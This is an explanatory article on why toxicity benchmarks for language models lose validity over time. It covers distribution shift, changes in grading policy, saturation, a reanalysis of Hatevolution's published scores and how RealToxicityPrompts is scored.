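# How safety benchmarks for language models go out of date: distribution shift and saturation in toxicity tests

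## What toxicity tests measure and how their data can go out of date

A safety benchmark for language models is a set of test items and a scoring method. Researchers and companies use it to measure how often a model produces unsafe content or accepts it as harmless. Toxicity benchmarks are safety benchmarks for hateful, harassing, threatening or otherwise abusive language. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who hoped that others would use such tests to follow progress and compare models. Those in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for their own decisions. They preferred user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe output).

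Toxicity benchmarks go out of date partly because most are static. Their items, labels and categories stay as they were at release, while people coin new insults, companies rewrite their content rules and users bring new problems to chatbots. In a dynamic benchmark, developers renew the items, labels or categories after release, or generate the test conversations during testing. Static benchmarks still remain in use for a long time. Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have nothing comparable to the version numbers and deprecation notices that warn users against old releases of software libraries.

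### Detection tests and generation tests

In a detection test, the model labels texts. Each item is a text with a reference label, which annotators assigned using a written guide. Two invented examples are "Nobody wants you here, so stop posting", labelled "unsafe", and "Stop posting the answers, I haven't finished the puzzle", labelled "safe". The model receives only the text, and the scoring method compares its answer with the reference label.

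In a generation test, the model being tested responds to a prompt, such as "Write a message that will make my classmate too ashamed to come to school", and a grader scores the response. The prompt has no reference label for the answer, since nobody knows in advance what the model will write. The grader, usually a classifier or another language model, applies a rule such as "the response must not humiliate a private person", under which a refusal passes and a cruel message fails. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from 2020, is a test of this kind. A language model continues each opening, and the Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, rates the continuation.

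A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on the other. A model can reliably recognise abuse and still write it when asked, and a model that refuses every cruel prompt may misjudge a sarcastic post.

Generation tests mostly report a single pass rate. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) used the proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Detection tests need more than a single pass rate because a classifier can either miss abuse or flag harmless text.

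### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier checks ten texts, four unsafe and six safe. It flags five as unsafe, three correctly and two wrongly, so it misses one unsafe text and correctly clears four safe ones.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier caught, here 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

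F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

For the class "safe", the classifier was right about four of the five texts it called safe, so precision is 0.80. It recognised four of the six safe texts, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 values, 0.70.

Macro F1 is useful because it is low for a classifier that ignores one class. In the example, a classifier that calls every text safe would be right on six of the ten, an accuracy of 0.60. Its F1 for the unsafe class would be 0, which would lower its macro F1 to 0.38.

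Macro F1 values from different papers may not be comparable, because Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the F1 values of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the ten texts the results are 0.697 and 0.704, a negligible difference, but the gap can reach 0.5 when a classifier's errors are heavily skewed in one direction.

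### A score as an average

Write x for an input, y for its right label, f(x) for the model's answer and s(f(x), y) for the points on one item: 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. The score that people want from a detection test is an average over the texts that the model will meet in use:

S = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) · s(f(x), y)

P(x) is the frequency of each text, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for text x. Nobody can compute S directly, since nobody has the full distribution of future texts, so a benchmark with n items estimates it by the mean number of points per item. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes a model's true error rate from its error rate on a finite test set. The estimate is sound as long as the items come from the same P(x) and the labels follow the same P(y|x) as the texts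 in use. Precision, recall and F1 are ratios of counts, but each count divided by n is an average of this form, so what follows applies to them too.

P(y|x) is a probability because even specialists are often unsure which label is right. One developer told Li and colleagues that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm within their own field.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data in the benchmark and the data to which people apply its score. The formula can show which part has changed.

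### Covariate, concept and label shift

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the right label for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose users begin to spell a familiar insult with digits to evade filters. An annotator would have called the new spelling unsafe in any year, but the old benchmark contains few examples of it. Suppose also that a classifier is right on 95% of plainly worded posts and 60% of disguised ones. On a benchmark with 90% plain and 10% disguised posts, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. If half of the real posts are later disguised, its accuracy on all real posts is 0.775, even though the classifier and the right labels haven't changed.

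*Shift Happens* (2021) notes that covariate shift can make a classifier underperform unless it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it gives the most probable label for every possible text. Such a classifier would remain the best choice however P(x) changed. Real classifiers do poorly on some kinds of text, which a new mix of inputs may make more common.

**Concept shift** is a change in the right label for the same input, or formally a change in P(y|x). *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word that once referred only to ham and later became a political insult as well. If a benchmark labelled the remark "What a gammon" as "safe" before the new meaning spread, that label is now doubtful.

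Definitions of concept shift differ on whether the distribution of inputs, P(x), can also change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) holds it fixed, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) allows it to change. The wider definition suits toxicity better because a word that takes on a new meaning usually also appears in new sentences.

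Concept shift can occur even when nobody's standards change. Michel gives the example of slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed among themselves. Whether such a word is abusive depends on who uses it, which a dataset containing only text doesn't record. Suppose a sentence x is abusive only when an outsider writes it. If outsiders account for 20% of its uses on one forum and 70% on another, P(unsafe|x) is 0.2 on the first and 0.7 on the second.

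Changes in content policy give the clearest examples of labels going out of date. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on hostility between men and women from 50,000 posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, labeled at four risk levels from safe to high. They define the right label for a post at a given time as its label under the policy then in force. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts received different labels although their content stayed the same. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the old labels would score 80% against the new ones.

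**Label shift** is a change in the share of unsafe items, P(y), while what safe and unsafe texts look like, P(x|y), stays the same. Mohseni and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which is rarer in summer than in winter but looks the same on an X-ray. In toxicity, label shift would occur if the share of abusive posts on a forum doubled during an election campaign but the kind of abuse didn't change. Label shift can also be present when a benchmark is released, if developers include many unsafe items to have enough to measure while a real forum contains mostly harmless posts.

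The effect depends on the measure. Suppose the classifier from the ten-text example keeps its error rates, but there are now 60 safe texts for every four unsafe ones. It still catches three of the four unsafe texts and flags a third of the safe ones, but that third now amounts to 20 false alarms instead of two.

| Measure | 4 unsafe, 6 safe | 4 unsafe, 60 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for unsafe texts | 0.75 | 0.75 |
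| Precision for unsafe texts | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| F1 for unsafe texts | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that precision and macro F1 depend on how common each class is, while recall does not. A fall in macro F1 between two years may therefore mean only that abuse became rarer.

### Changes in category mix and new kinds of harm

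Toxicity benchmarks usually divide their items into categories such as hate, threats and sexual content. The proportions of these categories are the category mix. If category k makes up a share αₖ of the items and the model scores Sₖ on it, the overall score is

S = Σₖ αₖ Sₖ

The shares can change from αₖ to βₖ while the texts within each category stay the same, which Michel lists as sub-population shift. If the correct label depends on the text and not on the category it came from, this changes P(x) but not P(y|x), so it is a covariate shift. A model that scores 0.95 on threats and 0.75 on hate scores 0.91 overall when 80% of the items are threats and the rest are hate, but 0.83 when 40% are threats.

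A change in the mix can also alter the overall share of unsafe texts, which looks like label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes this overlap between covariate shift and label shift, and removes it by using "covariate shift" only when P(x|y) changes too. P(x|y) normally does change here, because unsafe texts with more hate and fewer threats look different as a group.

Small changes in the mix of posts are easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier is right on half of the posts that attack people for their identity and on 95% of all other posts. If the attacks grow from 1% to 3% of posts, overall accuracy drops only from 94.6% to 93.7%, but the number of misjudged attacks triples. For this reason, *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, criticises monitoring methods based only on the whole input distribution.

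When a benchmark already contains the relevant categories, evaluators can correct their proportions by multiplying each item's points by the ratio of its real frequency to its frequency in the benchmark. Weighting by prevalence, the share of real conversations that fall into a category, is a version of this. The method fails for a harm missing from the benchmark, because the ratio would require dividing by zero. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example in which the available data include no women, so reweighting the data from men cannot fill the gap.

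A new harm category is, in these terms, a region of x to which the benchmark gave no weight. If a share ε of real inputs falls in that region, the real score is

S = (1 − ε) · S_covered + ε · S_new

and the benchmark supplies no information about S_new. With S_covered at 0.99 and ε at 0.05, the real score could lie anywhere between 0.94 and 0.99. The range looks comfortable, but on the new harm itself the model could fail every time. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, developed a method for training models when the test data reach beyond the training data, and even their method requires some labelled examples from the uncovered region.

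Most safety benchmarks can have this problem. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks they studied, or 81%, as tests of risks that the developers had defined beforehand. AIR-BENCH, a 2024 benchmark with categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, covers many harms, but later laws can cover harms that it leaves out.

The literature has no settled term for the arrival of unseen classes. Tamang and colleagues treat it as a form of concept shift, while Mohseni and colleagues put such inputs under a separate heading, "out-of-distribution samples". For a toxicity benchmark, the useful distinction is between texts it already contains and texts it lacks. Developers can relabel existing texts that were marked "safe" but that the rules now forbid, whereas someone has to write or collect the missing ones.

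### How a policy enters a generation test

In a generation test the place of the label belongs to the grader's verdict. Write π for the policy and v for the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

S = Σₓ P(x) · v(x, f(x); π)

Concept shift happens in generation tests when a new policy turns a pass into a failure, even though the prompt and the model's output stay the same.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) isolates the effect with pairs of test rows. In each row, the task is to decide whether a chatbot's response violates a stated safety principle. The two rows in a pair differ only in the clause that states the principle, so the right answer can differ even though the response is the same.

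*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) shows the size of the effect most clearly, using an image benchmark called SafeEditBench. The benchmark's developers applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. None of the images was unsafe under the most permissive policy, but 59% were under the strictest, which forbids even an embrace. A program that always answered "safe" would therefore be 100% accurate under the most permissive policy and 41% accurate under the strictest. Those two policies are deliberate extremes, so the difference shows little about how much a company's rules change in a year. The relabelling of a fifth of the posts in *CaseLaw* is a better guide to an ordinary revision, although it covers a single contentious subject on one platform.

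Grader verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the correct label. Lu and colleagues observe that a language model may give different verdicts on the same content when run twice with the same prompt, and that small changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter decisions. If the rule still means the same thing, such a change is grader error, not concept shift. Replacing the grader under an unchanged policy also changes the scores, and a reader who sees only the scores could mistake this for a change in the models.

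Generation tests also have a weakness that detection tests lack. The grader scores the outputs of the model under test, so its inputs change with every new model even if the prompts stay the same. Because of this covariate shift, a grader that its developers checked against the blunt replies of older models may be less accurate on the long, hedged replies of newer ones.

### Saturation

A benchmark can also stop being useful because the model, f, improves, even if P(x), P(y|x) and the policy stay fixed. Suppose five leading models each pass between 197 and 199 of 200 prompts. The best and worst differ by only two prompts, so a second run could reverse their order.

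*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, for instance because all five models pass about 70% of the prompts, the paper calls this stagnation, since better models may still spread the scores out again. The ceiling can be below 100%, because a perfect classifier would score only 97% on a benchmark where 3% of the reference labels are wrong. The paper therefore uses the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling. It also turns the definition into a numerical index.

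Saturation on a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task. On a toxicity test, however, that mastery covers only the texts and rules of the year in which developers made the test. A model that scores 99% on old items may still perform poorly on disguised insults or on a harm that nobody had named at the time. A high score may also result from data leakage, which occurs when test items end up in a model's training data.

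Saturation and distribution shift need different fixes. Harder prompts can separate models again on a saturated test, but they don't correct outdated labels. Correcting the labels may still leave the top models' scores as close together as before. OpenAI's disallowed-content tests, which prompt its models for material that its policies forbid, are an example of saturation.

Real cases often combine several changes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues did not try to separate shifts in meaning, topic and tone, which they considered notoriously hard to do. The table gives the main kind of change in each of seven cases.

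| Case | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech benchmarks and dated posts, 2017–2022 | Topics, vocabulary and the meanings of words | Covariate shift and concept shift |
| RealToxicityPrompts and the Perspective API | The scoring classifier, or the task set for the model | Change of grader; covariate shift |
| Annotators and content rules | Who assigns the labels, and under which rules | Concept shift; biased labels |
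| AIR-BENCH, 2024–2026 | Harms named in new laws | New harm category |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | A harm that earlier tests left out | New harm category |
| OpenAI's disallowed-content tests | The models, whose scores approached the ceiling | Saturation |
| Harms in real conversations | How common each harm is in use compared with the test | Category mix (covariate shift); label shift |

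## Hate speech benchmarks compared with dated posts from 2017 to 2022

Most hate speech benchmarks don't date their texts, so their scores can't show how well a model handles the language of a particular year. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on posts from 2017 to 2022 and on sentences containing newly coined words. They compared the results with those from four static benchmarks and concluded that static benchmarks don't reliably measure performance over time.

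The published figures support a narrower conclusion. Many models did worse on hateful posts from later years, but for several, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, most of the decline comes from a falling share of hateful posts in the data. All 20 models date from before 2025, so the scores don't cover newer ones.

### How abusive language changes

The word "gammon" gained its new meaning, moved into a new topic (politics) and became more negative at the same time. Other words change in only one of these ways. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of terms for Asian communities that became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic while still referring to the same people, which is also concept shift.

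Reclaimed slurs change in the opposite direction from "gammon", by gaining harmless uses. A classifier trained only on the old uses of these words misses abuse that contains "gammon" and flags harmless posts that contain reclaimed slurs.

Abuse can also change while words keep their meanings. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, describe an orchestrated attack in 2020 on the Al Jazeera journalist Ghada Oueiss. Twitter users circulated a doctored video that appeared to show her naked in a jacuzzi, and many hateful messages then referred to the jacuzzi. In this example of covariate shift, a benchmark from 2019 would contain nothing like these messages, although its annotators would have recognised them as abuse.

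The idea of harm also changes, but more slowly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite research showing that harm-related concepts have broadened over the past 50 years. Companies can also immediately change the correct label for a post by rewriting their content rules.

### Earlier studies of classifiers trained on old posts

Before *Hatevolution*, researchers mostly asked whether a classifier trained on old posts still works on new ones. In 2020 Florio and colleagues studied Italian hate speech about immigrants. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, adding training posts written close in time to the test posts greatly improved detection, while simply adding more posts did not. In 2022 McGillivray and colleagues listed words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020, and showed that such a list can improve a classifier trained on a small, older dataset.

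Jin and colleagues extended this work to five datasets in four languages, dividing each dataset both randomly and chronologically. In the random split, training and test posts came from the same period. In the chronological split, they trained the classifier on the oldest 70% of posts and tested it on the newest 15%. They sorted abusive and harmless posts by date separately before dividing them, so both splits had the same share of abuse. Label shift therefore can't explain a difference between the two scores.

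The table gives macro F1 for RoBERTa on the English datasets and for BERT on the others. Both are language models from 2018–2019 that researchers fine-tune (train further) for a specific task.

| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | −0.169 |
| English, abuse and hate | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | −0.005 |
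| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | −0.008 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | −0.097 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | −0.007 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that losses are larger over longer periods, but the Chinese dataset doesn't fit this pattern. They suggest that it may have changed less because it covers only sexism, or because of its language or collection method.

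The first dataset also shows that later posts are not necessarily harder to classify. Jin and colleagues tested OpenAssistant, a chat model with 30 billion parameters, on the same posts without training it on the dataset. Its macro F1 was 0.643 on the random test set and 0.715 on the newest tweets. RoBERTa's drop in performance therefore seems to come from a mismatch between its old training tweets and the new test tweets. The equal shares of abuse don't rule out a change in the kinds of abuse, because Jin and colleagues had merged sexism and racism into one class, and the balance between the two could vary over time.

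These results matter for benchmarks because many developers test a classifier on posts drawn at random from the same dataset as its training posts. On the first dataset, such a test would have given a score of 0.83, compared with 0.66 on the newest tweets. The results are less informative about a general-purpose language model that was not trained on a single dated collection.

### The models and texts in *Hatevolution*

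Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including several sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 and its offshoot FLAN-Alpaca, the multilingual mT0, four versions of RoBERTa trained to detect hate speech, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and the small model DeepSeek LLM. The 20 also included two commercial moderation tools, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API. The prompt was to classify each text in one word, as "respectful" or "toxic". The researchers excluded answers that didn't follow this instruction from the F1 calculations.

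The first experiment used 3,000 Reddit comments from a dataset of online attacks that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. For each year from 2017 to 2022, Di Bonaventura and colleagues calculated separate F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its yearly results, so each year counts equally, however many posts it has.

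Unlike the static benchmarks, the dataset has dates, but it is poorly suited to studying changes in English. Haber and colleagues wanted comments in the languages of Singapore and its neighbours, so they filtered out comments written only in English. About 81% of the full dataset's 15,000 comments are in Indonesian, and 84% come from one forum, r/indonesia, so a British insult such as "gammon" is unlikely to appear. Haber and colleagues produced the English version with Google Translate, which can replace a new slang word with an old English one.

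Translation may also make abuse harder to detect. In tests by Haber and colleagues, an English model detected 49.6% of the attacks in the translated test set, while the best Indonesian model detected 68.2% in the original. The two models also differ, so translation may account for only part of the gap.

The labels don't match the prompt exactly either. Haber and colleagues asked annotators to mark "online attacks", meaning anger, aggression or malice directed at an identifiable target. About 71% of the attacks were on individuals and only 9% on social groups, so few would count as hate speech in the usual sense. A comment full of swear words but with no target isn't an attack under this definition, though a model could reasonably call it toxic. All three annotators agreed on only 49% of the comments.

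The annotators applied one guide to every comment, whatever its date, so a comment from 2017 carries the label that people gave it several years later. The experiment can therefore show whether models classify posts from some years less accurately than others, but not whether standards changed between 2017 and 2022.

### Falling scores on hateful posts

GPT-4o had the best overall result, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that, in most models, F1 generally fell for hateful posts and rose for non-hateful ones. They attribute this to classifiers that rely too heavily on older word associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and so miss newer ones.

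The models' training dates fit this explanation poorly. Every model for which Di Bonaventura and colleagues list a cutoff had training data up to September 2021 or later. GPT-4o's data ran to October 2023, after the last post in the experiment. It still scored 0.12 lower on posts from 2020 than on posts from 2017, although the language of those years was well represented on the internet by the time OpenAI trained it.

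Label shift could also explain this pattern. When hateful posts become rarer, a classifier's F1 for them falls even if its error rates stay the same, as in the earlier ten-text example. Its F1 for non-hateful posts tends to rise.

*Hatevolution* doesn't report the share of hateful posts by year, but the results of its weakest model reveal it. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of zero for hateful posts in every year, so it labelled almost everything non-hateful. For such a model, recall on the non-hateful class is 1 and precision equals the non-hateful share p. Its F1 for that class is therefore

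F = 2p / (1 + p), which gives p = F / (2 − F)

The model's F1 for non-hateful posts was 0.6708 in 2017 and 0.8278 in 2022. The share of hateful posts therefore fell from about 50% to 29%.

Two checks support these figures. The Moderation API almost never flagged a post, and its scores are possible only if at most 50% of posts were hateful in 2017 and at most 30% in 2022. Haber and colleagues also give yearly figures for all 15,000 comments, in which the share of attacks falls from 51.9% to 38.7%. The decline is smaller there, but the test set has a lower share of attacks overall, 945 in 3,000 comments.

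GPT-4o's two F1 values for 2017 are consistent with a sample of 120 posts in which it correctly flagged 48 of about 59 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 19 of about 61 others. Its recall was therefore about 0.81 and its false alarm rate about 0.31. The last column of the table shows what its F1 would have been if these two rates had stayed fixed and only the share of hateful posts had changed. *Hatevolution* does not report the shares or the last column, which are derived from the published scores.

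| Year | Share of hateful posts | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | F1 expected from label shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Label shift alone would have lowered the score by 0.13, about four fifths of the 0.16 fall. The 2022 scores are consistent with a set of 719 posts, about 211 of them hateful, of which GPT-4o caught 171. Its recall was about 0.81 in both 2017 and 2022, but its false alarm rate rose from about 0.31 to 0.36, which accounts for the rest of the fall.

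The same calculation gives mixed results for other models. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large as their example of long-term decline because its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. But its recall was about 0.49 in both years and its false alarm rate about 0.44, so label shift explains almost the whole fall. GPT-3.5-turbo's recall on hateful posts rose from about 0.87 to 0.93, even though its F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.53.

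FLAN-T5-xl's recall fell from about 0.74 to 0.66 and its false alarm rate rose from about 0.23 to 0.30, so label shift explains only a little over half of its decline. Label shift explains less than a third of the decline for the last of the four RoBERTa versions, which raised few false alarms.

These remaining declines could reflect changes in language, but the 2017 sample is too small to tell. It has only about 59 hateful posts, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's recall that year runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.89. The changes in FLAN-T5-xl's error rates could also be due to chance.

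The falling share of attacks doesn't mean Reddit became more civil either, because only 1,000 of the 15,000 comments were a random sample. Haber and colleagues picked 9,000 by searching for attack-related words and another 5,000 with the help of a classifier.

### Sentences with new words

The second experiment is a cleaner test because the right label should be the same for both sentences in a pair. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentence pairs from NeoBench, a collection of words that emerged between 2020 and 2023. The sentences in each pair mean the same thing, but one uses a new word in place of an older one. Some of the new words name new things, such as "long covid", some combine parts of existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and some are old words with new meanings, such as "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as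 hateful or non-hateful.

If a model changes its answer between the two sentences, it is wrong about at least one of them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues call this a label flip. Six of the 20 models flipped on more than 10% of the pairs, and FLAN-T5-large flipped most often, on 16.0%. GPT-4o flipped on 9.4% and the Perspective API on 2.9%.

Larger models weren't always more consistent. FLAN-Alpaca-large changed its answer between the two sentences in 4.0% of pairs, and the larger FLAN-Alpaca-xl did so in 14.1%. However, in another 10.9% of pairs, the smaller model followed the instruction for the original sentence but not for the one with the new word, which never happened with the larger model.

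A low flip rate can be misleading, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never flips. FLAN-T5-small, mT0-small and the Moderation API had flip rates of zero for this reason. If about 21 of the 341 sentences were hateful, a classifier that labelled every sentence non-hateful would get a macro F1 of 0.484, the same as the Moderation API's. Macro F1 in this experiment therefore depends heavily on very few sentences.

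The flip rates are also hard to interpret because Di Bonaventura and colleagues didn't test how often the models flip when an ordinary synonym replaces the original word. Some flips may therefore reflect sensitivity to any rewording. They also used each model's default settings, which make GPT models' output partly random, so GPT-4o might occasionally change its answer on an identical sentence.

Old words that gained new meanings, as "gammon" did, caused slightly fewer flips (5.3% on average) than words naming new things (6.4%) or words built from existing parts (6.5%). The experiment shows that unfamiliar vocabulary can change a model's judgment, but it provides little evidence about whether models recognise new insults, because most of the new words have nothing to do with abuse.

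### Do static benchmarks rank models differently?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ran the 20 models on four static benchmarks. HateXplain contains offensive posts, and the Implicit Hate Corpus contains indirect hate. HateCheck consists of short test sentences, many of which differ only in the group they mention. The fourth is a fixed test set from Dynabench, a project in which people wrote texts to fool a classifier.

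The comparison between the benchmarks and the two experiments uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The published correlations with the static benchmarks run from −0.28 to −0.15 for the dated posts and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the sentence pairs.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe the relationship with the dated posts as negative overall, but all eight of their 90% confidence intervals include zero. The interval for HateCheck and the dated posts, for example, runs from −0.59 to 0.13. At face value, these figures show only that the researchers found no clear agreement between the rankings, not that the correlation is negative.

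Even that conclusion is doubtful, because the scores published in the same paper give different correlations. Ranking the 20 models by their average on the dated posts and by their macro F1 on each static benchmark gives these results:

| Static benchmark | Published correlation with the dated posts | Correlation recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | +0.70 |
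| Dynabench | −0.15 | +0.70 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | +0.66 |

All four recalculated correlations are clearly above zero under the paper's own formula for confidence intervals. They might differ from the published correlations because the paper ranked models on the dated posts in a different way, such as by how stable they were. But that couldn't explain why the paper reports a correlation of 0.39 between HateCheck and Dynabench, two static benchmarks, when its scores give 0.93. An error in the published correlations therefore seems likely.

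The static benchmarks could identify models that barely worked as classifiers, but they gave little information about which of the others would do best on the dated posts. Much of the agreement in the recalculated figures comes from six models that did badly almost everywhere. Five of them rarely called a dated post toxic, and the sixth, DeepSeek LLM, followed the instruction on about 10% of items or fewer in each static benchmark. Among the other 14 models, the correlations with the dated posts fall to between 0.20 and 0.37, and with so few models their confidence intervals again include zero. GPT-4o, for instance, came first on the dated posts and eleventh on the Implicit Hate Corpus.

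### Models trained on adversarial examples

The four RoBERTa versions provide the paper's best evidence that a static benchmark can mislead. Their developers trained them over successive rounds of Dynabench. In each round, people wrote texts that the current classifier got wrong, and the developers added these texts to the training data for the next version. This training could plausibly prepare a classifier for new kinds of abuse.

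| Version | HateCheck | Dynabench | Dated posts | Sentence pairs with new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Round 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Round 3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Round 4 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

*Macro F1. For the dated posts, the average over both classes and all six years.*

The classifier improved greatly on HateCheck, but rounds 2 to 4 brought no gain on the dated posts, and the later versions also changed their predictions more often when a sentence contained a new word. A developer who looked only at HateCheck would conclude that the classifier had become far better. Label shift can't explain the difference between versions, because all four classified the same posts.

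Di Bonaventura and colleagues point out that adversarial training can expose a model to texts that are unrepresentative of those it will have to classify in use. People who try to fool a classifier write differently from people who are angry on Reddit. The improvement on Dynabench is unsurprising, since its test set comes from the same process as the training data. Time may not explain the lack of improvement on the dated posts, because machine-translated Indonesian comments differ from HateCheck's short English sentences in many ways besides their dates.

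Regular training on new posts didn't solve the problem either. The paper used TimeLMs as a baseline, a series of RoBERTa-based models regularly updated with recent social media posts. These models' scores varied less from year to year but averaged only 0.37 on the dated posts, about the same as DeepSeek LLM.

### Evidence from ordinary Twitter traffic

There appears to be no published replication of *Hatevolution* on models from 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether current models show the same weaknesses. The closest newer evidence, *HateDay* (2025), compares academic datasets with ordinary traffic rather than one year with another. Its dataset was built to represent a single day on Twitter worldwide. Models were much worse at detecting hate in it than their results on academic datasets suggested, especially in non-European languages.

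*HateDay* attributes the gap partly to the models' difficulty in telling hate from merely offensive speech. Academic datasets also emphasise different groups from those that people on Twitter attack most often.

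## RealToxicityPrompts and the Perspective API when the scorer or the task changes

The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts have not changed since its release in 2020. Its scores have changed because Google retrained the benchmark's grader, the Perspective API, without announcing every update. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed the API, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the API will stop running after December 31, 2026.

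The task is also dated, because people now mostly give language models questions and instructions. A model's score on half-finished sentences may be a poor predictor of how it handles those.

### From a sentence opening to a score

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took its sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Perspective scored each sentence from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text more likely to be toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

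Toxic sentences are rare online, so RealToxicityPrompts took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. It split each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored both halves separately. By these scores, 21,744 prompts were toxic (above 0.5) and 77,272 were not.

A model continues each prompt 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The continuations differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Perspective then scores each one. If tᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j of prompt i, the two main measures are:

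Expected maximum toxicity = the average over all prompts of maxⱼ tᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which maxⱼ tᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5

Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score below 0.3 and one scores 0.8. The prompt contributes 0.8 to the first measure and counts as toxic in the second. Both measures therefore reflect the most toxic of the 25 continuations.

Gehman and colleagues tested five models released between 2018 and 2020. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50. The other four models had toxicity probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60 on those prompts. On toxic prompts, GPT-3's toxicity probability was 0.87.

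A toxicity probability of 0.50 means that half of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25, not that half of the continuations were toxic. If every continuation had a 2.7% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be about 0.50, since 1 − 0.973²⁵ ≈ 0.50.

Later evaluations often report the share of all outputs that are toxic, which gives much smaller numbers. *Towards Safe and Ethical AI*, by Lee and Lee, cites OpenAI's figure of 0.73% for GPT-4's toxic responses. If that is a share of single responses, 25 attempts per prompt could give a toxicity probability (the chance of at least one toxic output) of up to 0.17. The improvement on GPT-3 is still large, but much smaller than comparing 0.73% with GPT-3's 50% would suggest.

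### What the 0.5 threshold does

The threshold turns each score into a pass or a failure. Suppose a model writes five continuations that score 0.10, 0.30, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.85. Three are below the threshold of 0.5, so the pass rate is 60%. If an update to Perspective lowers every score by 0.05, four of the same continuations pass and the rate rises to 80%, although the average score falls only from 0.45 to 0.40.

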